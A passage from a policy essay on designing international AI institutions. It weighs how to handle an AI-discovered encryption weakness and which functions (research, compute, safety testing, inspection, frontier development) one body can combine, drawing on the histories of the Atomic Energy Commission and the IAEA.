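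HAWK supports the first point, since an early attack kept a weak design out of use. The second point depends on how far behind the adversaries are. If they need three more years and defenders can replace the old encryption in two, a pause prevents anyone from stealing a finished attack in the meantime. If they need only six months, the pause mainly stops defenders from learning which systems to replace first. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that others could too, although both have similar models and some of the best mathematicians in the field.

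Time also matters because spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. If an embassy's messages have to stay secret for ten years and replacing its encryption takes two, an attack developed at any time in the next twelve years would expose some messages that should still be secret. Governments are therefore worse off if they learn of a possible attack late, even when nobody can carry it out yet.

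### The same discovery in each model

A research hub could publish an attack on a scheme like HAWK without hesitation, but it would struggle to keep secret an attack on encryption in daily use. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to newer encryption in the first half of 2027, and hospitals and ministries will probably take longer. The hub would have to protect the method for years while visitors came and went. It would do better to give the method to a small team elsewhere and publish only a warning.

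A safety body would be good at issuing that warning. American agencies warned the public on 2 December without identifying the weak systems, and rumours spread about which ones they were. Gongora's *Digital security* recounts that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two of the most common kinds of encryption, was at risk. Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* calls for independent groups that would issue short, updated assessments of what experts know, what must stay confidential and what people should do. An international body could do this more credibly than the NSA. But some of its members would have code-breaking agencies, which might prefer to leave the weakness unfixed for a while.

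The operator of a compute pool might never hear of the discovery, because it would belong to the user. The operator could make users promise to report such findings, but could not easily check that they did. The operator's bigger responsibility may be for the machines, because they could be used to run an attack that needs enormous computing power.

A standards setter would need to know which kind of encryption to retire, but not the method itself. It could then set a date by which banks and browsers had to stop using that encryption. The replacement standards have existed since 2024. Setting a date would unavoidably tell attackers which encryption to look at, because millions of people would have to be told what to replace. Some companies have given similar hints. thezvi notes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move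 away from one widely used elliptic curve.

Goldwasser's argument might fail only for the worldwide project. If a ban kept everyone else from building comparable AI, the project could stop work on the attack and wait for the world to change its encryption. A talented mathematician might still find the weakness without AI, but that would probably take longer. In the American-led versions, the NSA could well learn of the discovery before the allies did, and the allies would have to rely on the same safeguards that are supposed to stop the host government from taking the weights.

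The case supports the coalition model. According to VandeHei, the American companies and government had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. British officials knew enough to confirm it in December, but it is unclear when other allies learned of it. A European laboratory that made the discovery itself would tell European governments first.

Those governments would then face the NSA's problem, with more people involved. According to Faisal's account of the Reuters report, the agency is considering requiring people who do sensitive code-breaking work in the AI industry to hold American security clearances, which the government normally grants only to citizens. A coalition of a dozen countries would have to accept one another's clearances or keep most of its staff away from the discovery. It would also have to decide whether to tell the United States. American banks use the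 same encryption as European ones and send them money every day, so keeping the secret from Washington would leave Europe's own payments exposed.

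## Whether one laboratory can do several of these jobs

Most real proposals combine several functions in one laboratory. The Centre for Future Generations' laboratory, for example, is designed both to keep some discoveries secret, such as an attack on encryption, and to pay universities to publish their research. Combining functions is practical for founders because one treaty and one budget are easier to negotiate than five. Some functions help each other, but combining others gives staff a reason to do one of their jobs badly.

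### Combinations that work

A research hub and a compute pool fit together well, because the hub's researchers need computers and know how to use them. The Centre for Future Generations wanted RAISE, the EU's virtual institute for AI in science, to become the main user of the public share of the gigafactories. RAISE could start earlier on smaller AI factories and rented cloud computers. The EU's own share will be small, since member states and businesses are due to allocate at least 83% of the gigafactories' computing.

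In the European Future AI Initiative, too, one laboratory will both do research and divide the computing hours among projects. If outside universities can also apply for hours, the laboratory will be choosing between their projects and its own. Having a separate committee allocate the hours would solve this at little expense.

Safety research and measurement standards are even more closely related. If a researcher discovers that a model does much better with ten attempts than with one, a standard test must specify the number of attempts. Belfield points out that if national safety institutes agree on the steps for testing a particular danger, and their governments then require those steps, the institutes have written a standard. The institutes could also specialise, with one studying interpretability and another studying whether models help people make biological weapons.

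A hub can also help inspectors. The Centre suggests that RAISE develop chips that report their location, or how heavily they are used, without revealing the user's work. None of these combinations requires anyone to judge a colleague's product.

### The RAISE trilemma

Functions that are compatible in principle can still compete for money and need different kinds of management. In October 2025, after the European Commission published its strategy for AI in science, the Centre responded with a press release, *The RAISE trilemma*. It describes three things that RAISE could be:

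1. An enabler of academic research, which would give universities the computing and funding to do fundamental AI research at a modern scale.
2. A driver of real-world innovation, which would turn scientific breakthroughs into products, as the American agency ARPA and Germany's SPRIND try to do.
3. A frontier trustworthy AI laboratory, which would employ its own researchers to advance general-purpose AI.

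Max Reddel, the Centre's director for advanced AI, said the Commission's strategy was "trying to do too many things at once". Each option needs a different organisation. Universities mostly need machines and grants. Innovation programmes need directors who can take risks and move quickly, but RAISE was going to be a network with a secretariat. Its key decisions would probably need the support of at least 14 member states. A frontier laboratory needs its own staff to manage large training runs. It also needs far more money than the EU's next long-term budget could supply, and needs it much sooner.

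The Centre claims only that spreading effort across the three aims would probably weaken all of them, not that they are logically incompatible, so "trilemma" is a strong word. It cites the past 20 years of EU innovation policy as evidence but gives no example. The press release does not recommend any one of the options. The Centre had already recommended to the Commission a central hub with research programmes distributed across Europe, which combines the second and third options, and grants to universities would achieve some of the first. The trilemma therefore seems to come from RAISE's small budget and slow decision-making, and a richer and more independent institution might avoid it.

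The European Commission has mostly chosen the first option, without giving up the others. Science Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* reports that €600 million from the EU's research programme will go to the gigafactories. By comparison, €28 million was planned for networks of excellence in subjects such as materials science. In its *Apply AI* call, the Commission asks existing institutes to pilot another network, this one for fundamental research on AI.

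### Combinations that conflict

One institution can do both open and secret research if each has its own site and staff, but somebody has to decide which work is secret. The open researchers cannot avoid a sensitive topic unless someone tells them it is sensitive, and telling them is a leak. Secrecy can also make the closed work worse. Belfield argues that secrecy contributed to Cold War panics such as the American fear of a "missile gap", because too few people could check the facts. A secret project therefore needs critics who have security clearance but do not work on it.

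A laboratory that both builds frontier models and judges them has a more serious conflict of interest. Every developer needs to test its own models, but problems arise when one director is responsible both for finishing a model on time and for certifying that it is safe. A tester who asks for three more months is then delaying the project that funds everyone's salary.

To address this, the Centre proposes two panels of outside experts that would report to its laboratory's board. Its blueprint also provides for public feedback, but leaves ultimate control with the member countries. Those countries will have spent more than €30 billion and will want the laboratory to produce a model. Nuclear agencies provide the best historical evidence on whether oversight remains effective under that sort of pressure.

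### The Atomic Energy Commission

A 1954 law gave the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) three jobs: to continue making nuclear weapons, encourage private companies to use atomic energy, and protect the public from its hazards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the third job, describes these jobs as in many respects "inseparable and incompatible". During the 1960s, more and more critics complained that the AEC's rules on radiation and reactor safety were too weak. By 1974, according to the NRC, even supporters of nuclear power agreed that promotion and regulation belonged in different agencies.

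The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), a report on the bill that split the AEC, shows how unequal the agency's two sides had become. The committee called the regulatory division "weak and undernourished". Only 1,400 of the agency's 7,439 staff worked on regulation, and they had one laboratory, worth $1.7 million, out of technical facilities worth $9.7 billion.

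One of the AEC's failures had a different cause. An internal study found that the protection of bomb-usable material in private hands was "entirely inadequate", partly because the regulators gave it less attention than reactor safety. The two jobs did not conflict, but they competed for the regulators' attention, so the committee put them under directors of equal rank.

*Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), an official history of the split, records that President Ford signed the act on 11 October 1974. The NRC and a new energy research agency, which also took over most of the weapons work, opened the following January. The original bill would have made the regulator rely on the research agency's staff or outside contractors for its safety research. The Senate committee wanted the regulator to have its own research office and a guaranteed right to use the research agency's information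 and facilities. The committee expected the regulator's operating budget to rise from $54 million to $125 million, mainly because of this research.

This is good evidence that oversight can end up short of people and equipment inside an agency devoted mainly to development. It is weaker evidence that the arrangement made reactors dangerous, since the committee was arguing for its own bill and counted staff and dollars rather than accidents. Regulation's share of the money for developing and regulating civilian reactors had also risen before the split, from 3.8% in 1969 to 14% in 1974. The conflict of interest was one reason for the act. Another was that, during the energy crisis, the government wanted one agency for all energy research, and the AEC had the laboratories.

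The budget comparison does not apply well to AI, because testing a model costs far less than training one. If the Centre's laboratory spent 14% of its roughly €10.5 billion a year on testing, its testers would have about €1.5 billion, more than CERN's whole budget. They could still have no power to stop a release. AI is a harder case in one respect, because the AEC mostly licensed reactors that other organisations would own and run, whereas a joint developer would be judging its own model. Congress could also break up the AEC by passing a law, which took less than a year, but the members of an international laboratory would have to renegotiate a treaty.

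### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The IAEA still combines promotion and oversight. Its statute requires it to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes.

The combination of assistance and inspection is deliberate. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) describes it as part of a bargain in which countries receive nuclear assistance and agree not to seek nuclear weapons. A sovereign state can refuse inspectors, so the assistance gives it a reason to let them in. An American power company, by contrast, had to accept the AEC's rules whether or not the agency helped it.

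Some of the help given under this bargain may go to weapons programmes. Brown and Kaplow studied the agency's assistance projects since 1972 and found that countries receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making and reprocessing reactor fuel, were significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons. They suggest that the help made a weapons programme cheaper. But a government that already wanted a bomb would have good reason to ask for this kind of help, so the effect of the help may be smaller than the finding suggests.

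Other researchers disagree about the danger. Hymans (2011) argues that civil nuclear cooperation may often hold back developing countries' ability to build nuclear weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* gives much of the credit to policymakers, who feared that nuclear energy would spread weapons and took steps to prevent it. If that is right, promoting nuclear energy is fairly safe as long as policymakers stay concerned about proliferation and keep working to prevent it.

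There is less evidence about the effect on the inspectors themselves. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, writes that the agency's conflicting goals sometimes slow its adoption of new inspection tools, and that it is unclear which goal should come first. This is a real problem, though a much smaller one than the AEC's critics described.

The IAEA promotes nuclear technology but does not compete to build it, so its example gives little support to an inspectorate that trains frontier models. It gives more support to Belfield's proposed International AI Agency, which would carry out inspections, promote the use of AI and spread its benefits. Belfield mentions help with both skills and computing infrastructure. If Brown and Kaplow are right, helping with infrastructure is riskier, because large clusters are AI's closest equivalent to fuel-cycle technology. Training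 hospital staff to use a finished model would be safer, although peaceful and harmful uses are harder to separate for a general-purpose model than for a radiotherapy machine.

The IAEA also reserves board seats for the ten members most advanced in atomic technology. An AI agency with the same rule would presumably guarantee seats to the United States and China. The two countries might not join without that guarantee, but with it they would help supervise the people inspecting them.

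### An inspectorate beside a laboratory

Another solution is to create two institutions. In July 2024 the Future of Life Institute published a summary of a project by Belfield, for which it recommended a $15,000 grant. The project paired an inspectorate with a joint laboratory that would train all frontier models. Belfield's full paper, finished that September, explains how each institution would help the other.

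The laboratory would make inspection easier by concentrating the riskiest training runs in a few places. Countries would accept inspection partly to get advanced chips, and those that joined the laboratory would also get access to its models. The inspectorate would check that nobody outside was secretly training a comparable model, so the laboratory could take its time over testing.

After a model left the laboratory, the inspectors would also check that the licensed organisations holding its weights did not copy them again or retrain the model to do something dangerous. Belfield compares the laboratory to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations under the IAEA's supervision.

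The laboratory and the inspectorate might be too closely tied for the inspectors to be independent. If all frontier training happened in one laboratory, refusing to approve its next model would halt frontier AI everywhere, and every government that had paid for the model would object. Most of the people qualified to inspect the laboratory would have worked there or hope to. The summary described an international scientific project, but by September this had become a partnership led by the United States. Belfield suggests that the inspectorate could grow out of cooperation among allied safety institutes and the wider AI summits, in which China has taken part. If the inspectorate never grew beyond the allies, much the same governments would control both institutions.

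Separate legal status would not fix this. The Senate committee's 1974 remedies would help more: giving the inspectorate its own staff and research facilities, and guaranteeing its right to enter the laboratory. Countries outside the laboratory should also have votes in the inspectorate, and the inspectorate's budget should not depend on the laboratory's approval.

The inspectorate could operate without the laboratory by inspecting companies instead. The laboratory could train models without an inspectorate, but it could not reliably know what its competitors were doing, and rivals such as China would have to trust the laboratory's members about what happened inside it.

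### Starting with one function

Founders could also begin with one job and add others as they learn. CERN grew this way, building a series of larger and more expensive accelerators and deciding on each one separately. Belfield's laboratory and inspectorate would also grow in stages, and the laboratory's members would decide every year or two whether to pay for the next model. Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research*, favours starting even smaller, with a panel that only assesses the evidence, and a mistake at that stage would be easy to correct.

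The obvious objection to starting small is that it takes time. Belfield thinks the full set of institutions may take years or decades to build, and *A CERN for AI is a distraction* proposes going straight to an inspectorate. Starting small also helps only if the first job leads naturally to the next, and the AEC is a warning. It was making weapons when Congress also told it to promote and regulate civilian reactors, and Congress took twenty years to separate promotion from regulation.

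An AI laboratory's first function would determine whom it hired, which countries joined and how its buildings worked. A research hub could add a compute pool without much upheaval. If it added secret work, it would have to bar some members and visitors from rooms they were used to entering. Starting with strict security and opening up later would be easier, although it might put off the academics a hub needs.

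A safety body could expand into measurement standards, since it would already be developing the tests. Expanding into frontier development would probably destroy it, because companies would have been lending unreleased models to a future competitor. Its founders could rule out frontier development from the start, much as CERN's founders limited their laboratory to accelerators and scientific cooperation. The treaty could require a new vote and a separate budget for any other new function. Companies would then know what the body could become before they handed over their first model.
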